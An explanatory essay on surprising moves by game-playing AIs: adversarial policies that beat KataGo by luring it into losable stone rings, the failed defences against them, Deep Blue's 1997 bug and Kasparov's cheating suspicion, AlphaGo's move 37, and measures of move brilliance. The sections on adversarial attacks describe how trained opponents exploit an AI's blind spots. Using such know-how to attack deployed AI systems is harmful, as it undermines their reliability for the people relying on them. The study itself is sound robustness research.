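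Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent, and it won almost every game. They started with an untrained network and had it play against frozen copies of KataGo, first early and weak versions, then later ones, then versions that searched more. The new network learned only from its own side's moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies, which is the machine aid that Vinge's principle excludes.

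The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After a simple rule restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

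The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a more serious attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
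|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it the favourite.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but amateurs beat the attacker, and its search was still predicting replies as if it faced KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did far better. After studying the attacker's games, he won over 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones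 at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

This doesn't contradict Vinge's principle. The expert couldn't predict most of KataGo's moves, but one mistake he could rely on was enough for him to win.

KataGo's programmers gave it the right goal, and its planning was excellent, but its knowledge of Go was flawed. It badly misjudged one kind of position, and its opponent steered every game into positions of that kind.

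Playing strangely isn't enough to produce this result. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple scripted strategies, and none worked well against the version with the passing rule. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Its odd moves were highly skilled as a way to beat this copy of KataGo, but it was a poor Go player against opponents in general.

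### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined just 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against that version, even when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

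In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again, along with two others. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

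| Defence | Positions examined per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The network from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and the new attacks generally won less often than the original one had. But all the attacks in the table still captured a ring, varying its size or the stones inside it in ways a human would handle easily. Another attacker found a different weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 per cent of the games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

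*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a program that mixes the two types of network. In experiments, it played better, and significantly fewer of the ring-capturing program's attacks succeeded. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect the vulnerability comes from training by self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

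Human players are still interested in the method. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said the trick works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known it. A livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a thousand recorded games, but his claim is consistent with what the researchers' own expert did.

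### Strength as a single number

By the Elo formula, an attacker that scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo should be rated about 620 points above it. But KataGo is rated far above any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker. No three ratings can fit these results, because the attacker would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker.

Suppose each of the three always beat the next in a cycle, and every pair played equally often. Each would win half its games, so the formula would give all three the same rating and predict an even contest for every pairing, although one side would always win.

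A rating therefore summarizes results against a particular set of opponents. The rating graph on KataGo's training website is based on about two million games between KataGo networks. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly too high for that reason, and it uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This works among networks that learned in similar ways, but it gives no protection against an opponent trained to find the mistakes they all make.

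Wang and colleagues mention an earlier argument that such circles should become rare among very strong players of games like Go. That may still be true when all the players are simply trying to play well. KataGo's results in ordinary games against human professionals remain easy to forecast, and the ring attack is no reason to expect the professional to win.

The size of its advantage is less certain. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted even one win as a success, while computer analysis gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He had lost the first game with much the same head start. The forecasts probably differ because the experts were judging a human's chances. A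 program like KataGo learns to judge positions by playing against itself, so its 99 per cent is roughly the chance that an equally strong player would win from there. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

Shin lost the opener, in which KataGo surprised him with a second move that no rating could have predicted, an approach from an unusual distance. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin told reporters the move may have been a mistake worth about one point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. The move probably didn't decide the game, since the computer's estimate didn't swing in KataGo's favour until Shin's 103rd move. But a move that loses a little on the board can still be a good choice against a particular opponent.

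A program that may face hostile opponents needs both a rating and a measure of how often the best known attack beats it. Even that measure is only a minimum, because an untried attack may succeed more often. Against the network from the nine rounds of defence, one new attacker's win rate stalled at 4 per cent when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. A different attacker won 42 per cent of games even when the network examined sixteen times as many positions.

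## Deep Blue in 1997: a faulty move taken for depth, and a deep move taken for cheating

In May 1997, Kasparov played IBM's Deep Blue over six games in New York, in the most famous match in computer chess. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected him to score at least four of the six points. He scored 2½. His earlier win was a poor guide because IBM had since doubled the machine's speed and redesigned how it evaluated positions, mostly in secret. Even Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that he had thought a drawn match most likely.

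People still argue about two of Deep Blue's moves. One came from a software bug, but Kasparov's team reportedly took it for very deep calculation. The other was a strong move that the machine found by calculation, but Kasparov suspected that a human had chosen it.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the machine normally chose its moves. It examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches and scored positions by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, such as open columns for the rooks. It searched repeatedly, going one half-move (a move by one side) deeper each time, and then played the move with the best score. In three minutes it covered every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and it followed forcing lines much further. Its 480 chess chips worked in parallel, and small differences in timing could change the search, so a second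 copy of Deep Blue might not have played the same moves.

### The rook move in game 1

Chess notation names each square by its column letter and row number, and three dots after the move number mark a move by Black. By move 44 of game 1, Kasparov, playing White, had pawns side by side on f6 and g6, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue could have played 44...Rf5+, a rook move that attacks the king and forces a reply. Instead it played 44...Rd1, which moved the rook to the far edge of the board and did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov advanced one of them a step, and IBM's team resigned.

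The position was already lost. In notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, reprinted in Friedel (2014), *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, the rook check also loses if White finds the right king move, though one line runs for another 14 moves. In a forum thread (Corbit and others, *Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1997 game 2*), a participant ran the games through a 2021 version of Stockfish and listed three errors by Deep Blue in game 1, on moves 22, 34 and 36. The bug's move isn't on the list. Schaeffer and Plaat also report that later analysis found a draw for Deep Blue soon after the exchange of queens on moves 34 and 35. The bug probably didn't change the result of the game, and the moves that did affect it prompted no theories about hidden depth.

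Deep Blue's engineers describe the bug in slightly different ways. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Campbell told the radio producer Stephanie Foo that the program had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, but at the last second switched to what he called a random move. Feng-hsiung Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* names the intended move, 44...Rf5, and says a known bug replaced it with the losing one. A reader quotes the passage in another forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, where the main sceptic is Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty. According to Hsu, the same bug had made Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It had troubled the team for over a month before Joe Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1.

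These accounts are easy to reconcile. Hsu also calls the move in the training game "random", and traces the bug to the way the program handled its clock. Neither man says the program chose among its legal moves by chance. The bug may have been deterministic, but it broke the connection between the search and the move. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, gives an account that fits less well, in which the program couldn't find a desirable move and fell back on a fail-safe. Both engineers say it had a better move ready.

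Most of the evidence about how Kasparov's team interpreted the move is second-hand. Campbell says he heard that the team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, adds that Kasparov used his own chess computer and concluded that Deep Blue was trying to tempt him into a long, losing line. On this account, he took an apparent blunder as a sign that the machine was calculating deeply. The statistician Nate Silver said in a 2014 documentary that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Friedel, who had been on Kasparov's team, reported that remark and left readers to judge it.

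Kasparov denies that the move affected him. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1, in which Deep Blue had played just as he expected. In a passage from his memoir *Deep Thinking* (2017), quoted in the Corbit thread, the moves he says "really destroyed my composure" are from game 2.

### The bishop move in game 2

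Deep Blue played White in game 2 the next day. After 35 moves, both sides had the same pieces and number of pawns, but Kasparov's position was cramped. The greedy plan was to play the queen to b6 (36.Qb6) and win two weak pawns. Nunn wrote at the time that most programs, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, chose this move immediately. Black would then push a pawn from e5 to e4, giving his queen good squares.

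Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then put its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), directly in front of the pawn that Black wanted to push. Nunn called this "a cruel move" because it took away Black's only chance of becoming active. Greengard says the weak pawns were a kind of trap that computers had always fallen for.

After game 3, Kasparov told the audience that he knew how computers played, and suggested that people might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He said that only the world's best players could find 37.Be4, yet the same machine had missed what he considered an easy draw at the end of the same game. He repeated the accusation after losing game 6.

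Some later press reports mixed up the two moves. In a 2012 *Wired* article, Klint Finley describes a single mysterious move at the end of game 1 or the start of game 2, "depending on who's telling the story". He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined way of defending while ahead, then reports that a bug produced the move. But Deep Blue was losing when it played 44...Rd1 in game 1, so Seirawan must have been praising the move in game 2, which the bug did not cause.

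### Checking the search and the chess

Deep Blue logged every search, and *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014) links to the logs that IBM later put on its website. Hyatt reproduces the entry for 37.Be4. On the ninth and tenth passes, the program ranked 37.Qb6 first, with a final score of 0.55, an advantage of about half a pawn. On the eleventh pass, which looked one half-move deeper, Qb6 fell to 0.32 and Be4 scored 0.37, a lead of a twentieth of a pawn. Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", which corresponds in the log to this small difference in scores.

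Schaeffer and Plaat had given essentially this explanation in 1997. The queen move won material but gave Kasparov compensation, and Be4 kept the gains without that drawback. They say that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, but the log records only 199 seconds, and I would trust the log over their figure. According to Campbell and colleagues, the machine could search past its normal time limit if the score of its best move dropped by at least 0.15. The queen move's score had dropped by 0.23.

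They also single out one of the 8,000 features as critically important in game 2. A rook is worth more on a column that its own pawns don't block. Deep Blue gave a rook about half of this bonus when the pawn in front of it could clear the column by capturing something. Both of Deep Blue's rooks stood behind such a pawn until 36.axb5 opened the column.

A commenter under Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) objected that IBM could have edited the logs to hide cheating before publishing them. Tests with other programs avoid this problem. Hyatt gave the position at move 37 to Crafty on old hardware. Like Deep Blue, it started with the queen move, but the score fell and it switched to Be4 within half a minute. A participant in the Corbit thread tried Rebel 8, a PC program released in 1996, and it chose Be4 after an hour on an emulated computer. An old version of Fritz never found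 Be4. Stockfish gives Be4 a score of 2.28 and the queen move 0.64.

The original reason for suspecting human intervention was the belief that no machine could have found the move. These tests remove that reason, though they can't prove that nobody intervened. In his memoir, Kasparov says that he was wrong and owes the Deep Blue team an apology. He still describes the moves as unique for their time. The result with Rebel 8 makes that doubtful, although nobody worked out how long the test would have taken on a 1996 computer.

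Albert Silver's 2015 analysis with Komodo 8, then one of the strongest engines, makes move 36 look less remarkable. Komodo also chose 36.axb5, scoring it 0.84, but its analysis showed that 36.Qb6 was strong too, as long as White followed it with Be4 instead of taking pawns. That line ended with a score of 0.97. Even if White took one pawn first, a different queen move would still have won. Kasparov's trap was therefore much weaker than he and Nunn believed. Once Deep Blue had exchanged pawns, however, Stockfish scored the queen move clearly below Be4.

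The bishop move and the rook move also led to different results. The game lasted only one more move after 44...Rd1, whereas Deep Blue's queen and rook broke into Kasparov's position within a few moves of 37.Be4, and Nunn judged that Black was already lost at move 38. But the win is weak evidence for Be4 itself, since Deep Blue had a good position anyway. Comparing Be4 with the alternatives, as the engines do, is a better test of what it contributed.

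### Resigning a game he might have drawn

Deep Blue also made a serious mistake in game 2. On move 44, it had to move its king out of check and chose the wrong square. Kasparov resigned a move later. Overnight, chess players on the internet found that he could have drawn by playing 45...Qe3 and then checking the king forever. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and he thought for five minutes before he agreed.

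According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the draw lay slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search, while everything that justified 37.Be4 was within its reach. Kasparov had asked how one player could find such a hard move and miss such an easy draw. The explanation is that different things are hard for people and for search programs. Schaeffer and Plaat also point out that Kasparov missed the draw himself.

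Later analysts disagreed about whether it was a draw. In the Corbit thread, Uri Blass argued that White keeps an advantage by checking with the queen on move 47, and that programs rated the position equal only because both sides had equal material. Another participant replied that at least two programs had found a draw after running for almost 24 hours. Neither proved his case, and Blass, who offered to play White's side by correspondence, admitted that he wasn't sure he would win. The safest conclusion is that Kasparov gave up a good chance of a draw.

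Campbell thinks Kasparov overrated the machine and assumed that it would never make a mistake that allowed a draw. Greengard similarly says that Kasparov would have tried the queen move against a human, in case his opponent had miscalculated, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". If Kasparov had drawn game 2 and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

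### How an opinion of the player changes the odds

When a move looks like a blunder, an observer's odds that it has a hidden point depend on how often she thinks this opponent makes real blunders and how often she thinks the opponent plays good moves that look like blunders. Here is the calculation for three opponents, using invented numbers.

| Opponent, in her opinion | Bad-looking moves with a hidden point, per 10,000 moves | Real blunders that look the same, per 10,000 | Odds, hidden point to blunder |
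|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 1 | 500 | 1:500 |
| Grandmaster | 20 | 20 | 1:1 |
| Machine that hardly ever errs | 50 | 1 | 50:1 |

She sees the same move in all three cases, but she takes the win when a club player makes it and stays up all night looking for its purpose when the machine does.

The more highly she rates the machine, the less her own analysis can change her mind. Suppose she analyses the move with a chess program and finds no point to it, as she would if it was a blunder. If a grandmaster had a hidden point, she would expect to find it nine times out of ten, so her failure changes the odds of a hidden point against a blunder from 1:1 to 1:10. But if she believes that the machine sees much further than her program, she would expect to find its hidden point only one time in five, so her failure lowers the odds only from 50:1 to 40:1.

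She underestimated the number of real blunders because she counted only errors of chess judgement and left out bugs. If the program also malfunctions once in 200 moves, that adds 50 blunders per 10,000 moves, and the odds fall from 50:1 to about 1:1 before she has analysed anything. Checking the log would have been better still, if it showed that the program had selected a different move from the one it played.

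A high opinion of the machine can be reasonable. Nunn called Deep Blue's 24.b4 in game 4 "a very ugly move", but Komodo 8 chose the same move in 2014. Experts can also give a machine too much credit. Hyatt knew far more about chess programs than most people, but he at first dismissed the story of the bug. According to another participant in the thread, he had suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw, which would have meant an incredibly deep search. He changed his mind about the bug after reading the passages from Hsu's book.

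Kasparov suspected cheating in game 2 because he underestimated the machine. Suppose he was 99 per cent sure before 37.Be4 that Deep Blue was playing without help. If he thought a machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing that move and a grandmaster had a 1 in 2 chance, seeing it would raise the odds of human help 500-fold, from 1:99 to about 5:1. If he had known that a machine this fast also had a 1 in 2 chance of finding the move, he would have stayed 99 per cent sure that it had no help.

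A participant in the Corbit thread suspects that Kasparov's idea of computer chess came from Fritz, which was notorious for grabbing pawns. Folio (1997), a University of Alberta newspaper, says he underestimated the improvements to Deep Blue and discovered after game 2 how little he knew about it. Within one game, he seems to have gone from thinking no computer could play a move like 37.Be4 to thinking Deep Blue wouldn't miss a draw.

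Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise*, traces that second opinion to the bug. He proposes that Kasparov took 44...Rd1 for a sign of superior intelligence and lost game 2 as a result. The bug is well documented, and Greengard confirms that Kasparov overrated the machine by the end of game 2. But the claim that the rook move caused this is conjecture. Kasparov denies it, and the strong moves he faced in game 2 are enough to explain his change of opinion. The claim that the bug decided the match is weaker still. Kasparov had winning chances in game 4, and he lost the deciding game after a well-known opening mistake on move seven, which he probably made by playing two moves in the wrong order. Hyatt calls it "really a stretch" to blame that on a strange move in game 1.

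## AlphaGo's move 37 and its mistakes two games later

In March 2016, DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, entered the Go program AlphaGo in a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. Lee expected to win easily, but AlphaGo won 4–1. During the match, AlphaGo made a surprising strong move and, three days later, a run of surprising weak ones. Deep Blue's strangest move came from a bug, but AlphaGo chose all of these moves by the same method.

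### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so a program can't search every line to a useful depth. It can't judge a position by counting pieces either, because all the stones are worth the same. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo got round both problems. The paper's figures are for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind had five more months to train the program before it faced Lee.

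AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server. In tests, the version used in the match predicted 55 per cent of the human moves.

A second network, the value network, estimated who would win. To train it, the team first had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. The team then used the copy to play more than 30 million games and trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each.

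The search ran simulations that started from the current position. At each step, a simulation followed the move with the highest score:

score = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations through the position, and n is the number of those that continued with the move. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that humans are likely to play. It shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

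When a simulation reached a position that was new to the search, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate of it with the result of playing the game out to the end using a much cruder policy. That policy matched only 24 per cent of expert moves but took just two millionths of a second to choose a move. AlphaGo used the average to update Q for every move along the path. When the time was up, it played the move that had received the most simulations, since a few freak results can distort an average more than a count.

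AlphaGo therefore didn't choose its move at random. The article *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the simulations still involved some randomness, for example in the quick playouts. A second run from the same position might have produced slightly different averages and, if two moves were close, a different choice.

### A stone that looked like a mistake

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. With move 37, AlphaGo played away from a group of its own stones in the lower half of the board and put a stone diagonally next to Lee's, one line further from the edge.

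Go players call this a shoulder hit. It stops the opponent from expanding towards the centre but encourages them to take territory along the edge. Players usually think it gives away too much of that territory when the black stone is as far in as the fifth line.

One commentator called move 37 "a very strange move" and another thought it was a mistake, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). Fan Hui, who was by then advising AlphaGo's team, said he had never seen a human play it and called it beautiful. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that the commentators couldn't begin to judge the move's merits. Lee left the room for a while and took more than 12 minutes to reply. He resigned after move 211.

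David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, understood the move no better than the other spectators when AlphaGo played it. After the game he went back to the control room and looked at the program's calculations, which put the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

### What the 1-in-10,000 figure measures

The figure is the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. The chance that AlphaGo would play it could have been close to 100 per cent. For an observer whose forecast matches the network's, the move has a surprisal of log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. For an observer with a second copy of AlphaGo who had correctly given the move a 90 per cent chance, the surprisal would have been only 0.15 bits.

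The figure estimates what strong amateurs would do, since they were most of the players in the published training data, but *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* treats it as a statement about professionals. The estimate may also be rough, because Silver and colleagues report only how often the network's first choice matched the move actually played.

The number is small even compared with random play. The board had 325 empty points, so a random player had about a 0.3 per cent chance of choosing this one, 31 times the network's estimate for a human. An observer who used the human forecast to decide whether the player was strong or random would have counted move 37 as nearly 5 bits of evidence for random. Her arithmetic would be right, but the forecast didn't apply to AlphaGo, which was much stronger than the people whose moves the network had learned to predict and didn't choose its moves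 by sampling from that network.

### How search overrules a low probability

The low probability counted against move 37 in the search. AlphaGo gained nothing by surprising Lee, and the formula gives no bonus for originality. A simplified example with invented values shows how an unlikely move can still be chosen. Suppose the usual move has a 50 per cent probability of being played by a human and a steady Q of 0.10, a 55 per cent chance of winning. The unlikely move has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Before the search tries this move, it treats it as leading to an even game, with a Q of 0. After the search tries it, its Q is 0.20, a 60 per cent chance of winning.

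| Simulations so far | Score of the usual move | Score of the unlikely move | Next simulation goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.179 | 0.016 | the usual move |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 | the usual move |
| 50,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 | the unlikely move |
| 100,000 | 0.116 | 0.200 | the unlikely move |

For almost 50,000 simulations, the search doesn't try the unlikely move. Then that move's bonus for being untried exceeds the usual move's score, and the search tries it. The first trial goes well, so the unlikely move gets every simulation after that. By 100,000 simulations, it has slightly more than half of the total, so AlphaGo plays it. If the first trial had given a Q of only 0.05, the search would have gone straight back to the usual move.

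A hundred thousand simulations was a modest number for AlphaGo. A single processor thread could run about 1,000 playouts a second from an empty board, and the version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low probability. That would be true of a short search, but in a long one the human probability mostly determines how soon the search looks at a move, and a small advantage is then enough. In the example, the unlikely move would still come out ahead after 100,000 simulations if its winning chance were 56 per cent.

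### Was move 37 a good move?

As with Deep Blue's bishop move, AlphaGo's win alone is weak evidence that the move was good. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the match at the time, thought the advantage changed hands several times before the final stage. He called the shoulder hit "rare and intriguing" and praised Lee's answer as exquisite. Lee, however, said he never felt he was ahead.

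Neither Hassabis nor Google's post after the match gives AlphaGo's estimated winning chance for move 37 or for its second choice, so these sources don't let us compare the two. The move was clearly unusual and didn't lose the game, but it is much less clear how much it improved AlphaGo's chances.

### Move 78 and the collapse

Lee lost game 3 as well. In game 4, on 13 March, AlphaGo played Black again and was about ten points ahead, according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*. Lee then played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li, who hadn't expected it, called it a "divine move". A writer in the London Review of Books (2016) described it as a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition".

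Google reported that this move, too, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Moves with tiny probabilities turn up fairly often because there are so many of them, so two in three days is less of a coincidence than it may seem. If 200 of the legal moves in a typical position have a 1 in 10,000 chance each, a human will play one of them about once every 50 moves. Most of these moves are bad or unimportant, and nobody looks up their probability afterwards.

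AlphaGo replied badly, but at move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate dropped suddenly around move 87. AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves between moves 87 and 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimate had fallen below 20 per cent.

AlphaGo's odd moves in game 4 came from a collapse in its play, although by then there was a reasonable argument for trusting such moves. In game 2, commentators had taken its move 167 for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory. This fits how the program worked, since AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points.

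AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning could have helped an observer distinguish game 2 from game 4. Hassabis said that in game 2 the estimate was high from about halfway, when the commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. In game 4 it fell as the bad moves began. But it gave no useful warning at move 79, because the same networks and search produced the estimate and picked the move. KataGo's estimates have the same weakness, and are high just before it loses a ring of stones.

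### Why a losing program plays strangely

AlphaGo's goal and search method explain its bad play after move 78 without any frustration, although IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) describes the move as appearing to put the machine "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration.

AlphaGo ignored the margin when it was losing as well as when it was winning. Suppose it is one point behind and can play either an ordinary move or a crude threat that loses two more points if Lee answers correctly. A human would normally keep the game close and hope for a small slip later. AlphaGo might estimate its chances of winning at 9 per cent after the ordinary move and 10 per cent after the threat, because in a few simulations the opponent fails to answer correctly. The quick playouts used a weak policy, so the simulated opponent missed things that Lee would not. A longer search corrects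 some of these errors by examining the right answer more often. But when every move seems to lose about 90 per cent of the time, even a small remaining error can decide which one AlphaGo plays.

Forcing moves can also hide a loss. If the search has found a losing sequence, playing a threat that must be answered delays that sequence by two moves, and the search may then examine it less thoroughly. The program's estimate rises although its position is no better. The program can do this repeatedly, and each wasted threat may lose it points. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes for a program with this kind of search.

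Move 79 needs a different explanation, because AlphaGo still rated its position as winning. Ormerod suspected that the search had overlooked an important line by concentrating on others that seemed more relevant. The human probabilities may have contributed. At move 37, all of AlphaGo's simulations went into choosing its own next move. Lee's possible replies several moves ahead shared far fewer simulations, so a reply rated at 1 in 10,000 could easily get almost none.

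The best evidence on move 78 from a stronger program comes from AlphaGo's developers. In June 2016, Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, said that the team had fixed the weakness and that the new version kept Black's advantage after move 78. If so, the divine move worked because the version Lee faced couldn't answer it correctly, not because it forced a win. The move was still a complete success for Lee, since he only needed to beat that version.

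### Discovery or ordinary search?

After game 2, Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee (2024) took much the same view in *8 years later*, writing that in a game with so many possible positions, AlphaGo has to be creative and can't rely on calculation alone.

Dean (2026) takes a more sober view in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning at Cornell University, writes that DeepMind built the program from fairly standard pieces, most of which her students already know. She also quotes a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program", and basically agrees.

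AlphaGo chose move 37 by following the same steps it used for every routine move, including those that lost game 4. Some of the move's reputation rests on hearsay. In the forum post *what was so great about move 37*, the poster admits to often using the phrase as shorthand for superhuman creativity without knowing the details or ever having played Go. Someone replied that AlphaGo simply "knows" more about Go.

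AlphaGo's greater knowledge of Go is a large part of the case that move 37 was a discovery, because AlphaGo didn't get that knowledge by copying people. The network trained on human games gave the move almost no support, and a chess network that always plays the most likely human move would have discarded a move like it. The support had to come from the search and the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. David Silver said that AlphaGo "discovered this for itself", through "introspection and analysis". The first part of his description is accurate, but "introspection" overstates what running simulations involves.

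Later programs make this argument stronger. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without any human games. *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, an anniversary article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, recalls that after three days it beat an older version of AlphaGo 100–0. Self-play can clearly find excellent moves that nobody has taught the program. The same result is a reason not to treat the 2016 version's choices as the definitive standard for good Go.

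Hassabis now describes move 37 as evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitating experts and find new strategies. He thinks "true original invention" would take more, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo could never have met that standard, however well it played, because its developers gave it the game and the goal of winning.

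## Measuring chess moves that are unexpected and good

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. One famous example, such as AlphaGo's move 37, can't show how often surprising moves are good, so researchers need a way to score thousands of moves on how surprising and how good they are.

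Surprise is hard to measure because it depends on the observer, as Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Ada Lovelace had written a century earlier that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mainly because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same mental act.

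Whether a move is surprising depends on the observer, so researchers use two chess programs to measure moves that are both surprising and good. A weak one stands in for the surprised observer, and a strong one evaluates whether the move is good. The weak one can be a program that plays like a club player or a strong engine limited to a shallow search.

A move counts as unexpected and good if the weak judge rates it badly and the strong judge rates it highly. Most of a random player's moves fail this test because both judges rate them badly, and an obvious recapture fails because both rate it well. The test also misses good moves that the strong judge doesn't recognize. An old version of Fritz never found Deep Blue's bishop move from 1997, so if Fritz had been the strong judge, the move would have counted as a mistake.

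### Predicting which moves people call brilliant

Chess annotators mark a good move with one exclamation mark and a brilliant one with two. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) trained a neural network to pick out brilliant moves. They used 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant, 1,637 marked as good, and 4,518 with other non-negative annotations.

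Their weak judge was a version of Maia that plays at a rating of about 1900, and their strong judge was Leela. Each engine searched every position five times, examining 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 possible positions. From these ten searches, the researchers calculated 3,980 numbers for each move, such as the winning chance before and after it and how many alternatives also looked good. Guessing would score 50% on their measure of accuracy.

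| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winning chances from both engines' longest searches | 61% |
| Winning chances from all ten searches | 68% |
| All 3,980 numbers | 74% |
| All 3,980 numbers, with the best neural network | 79% |

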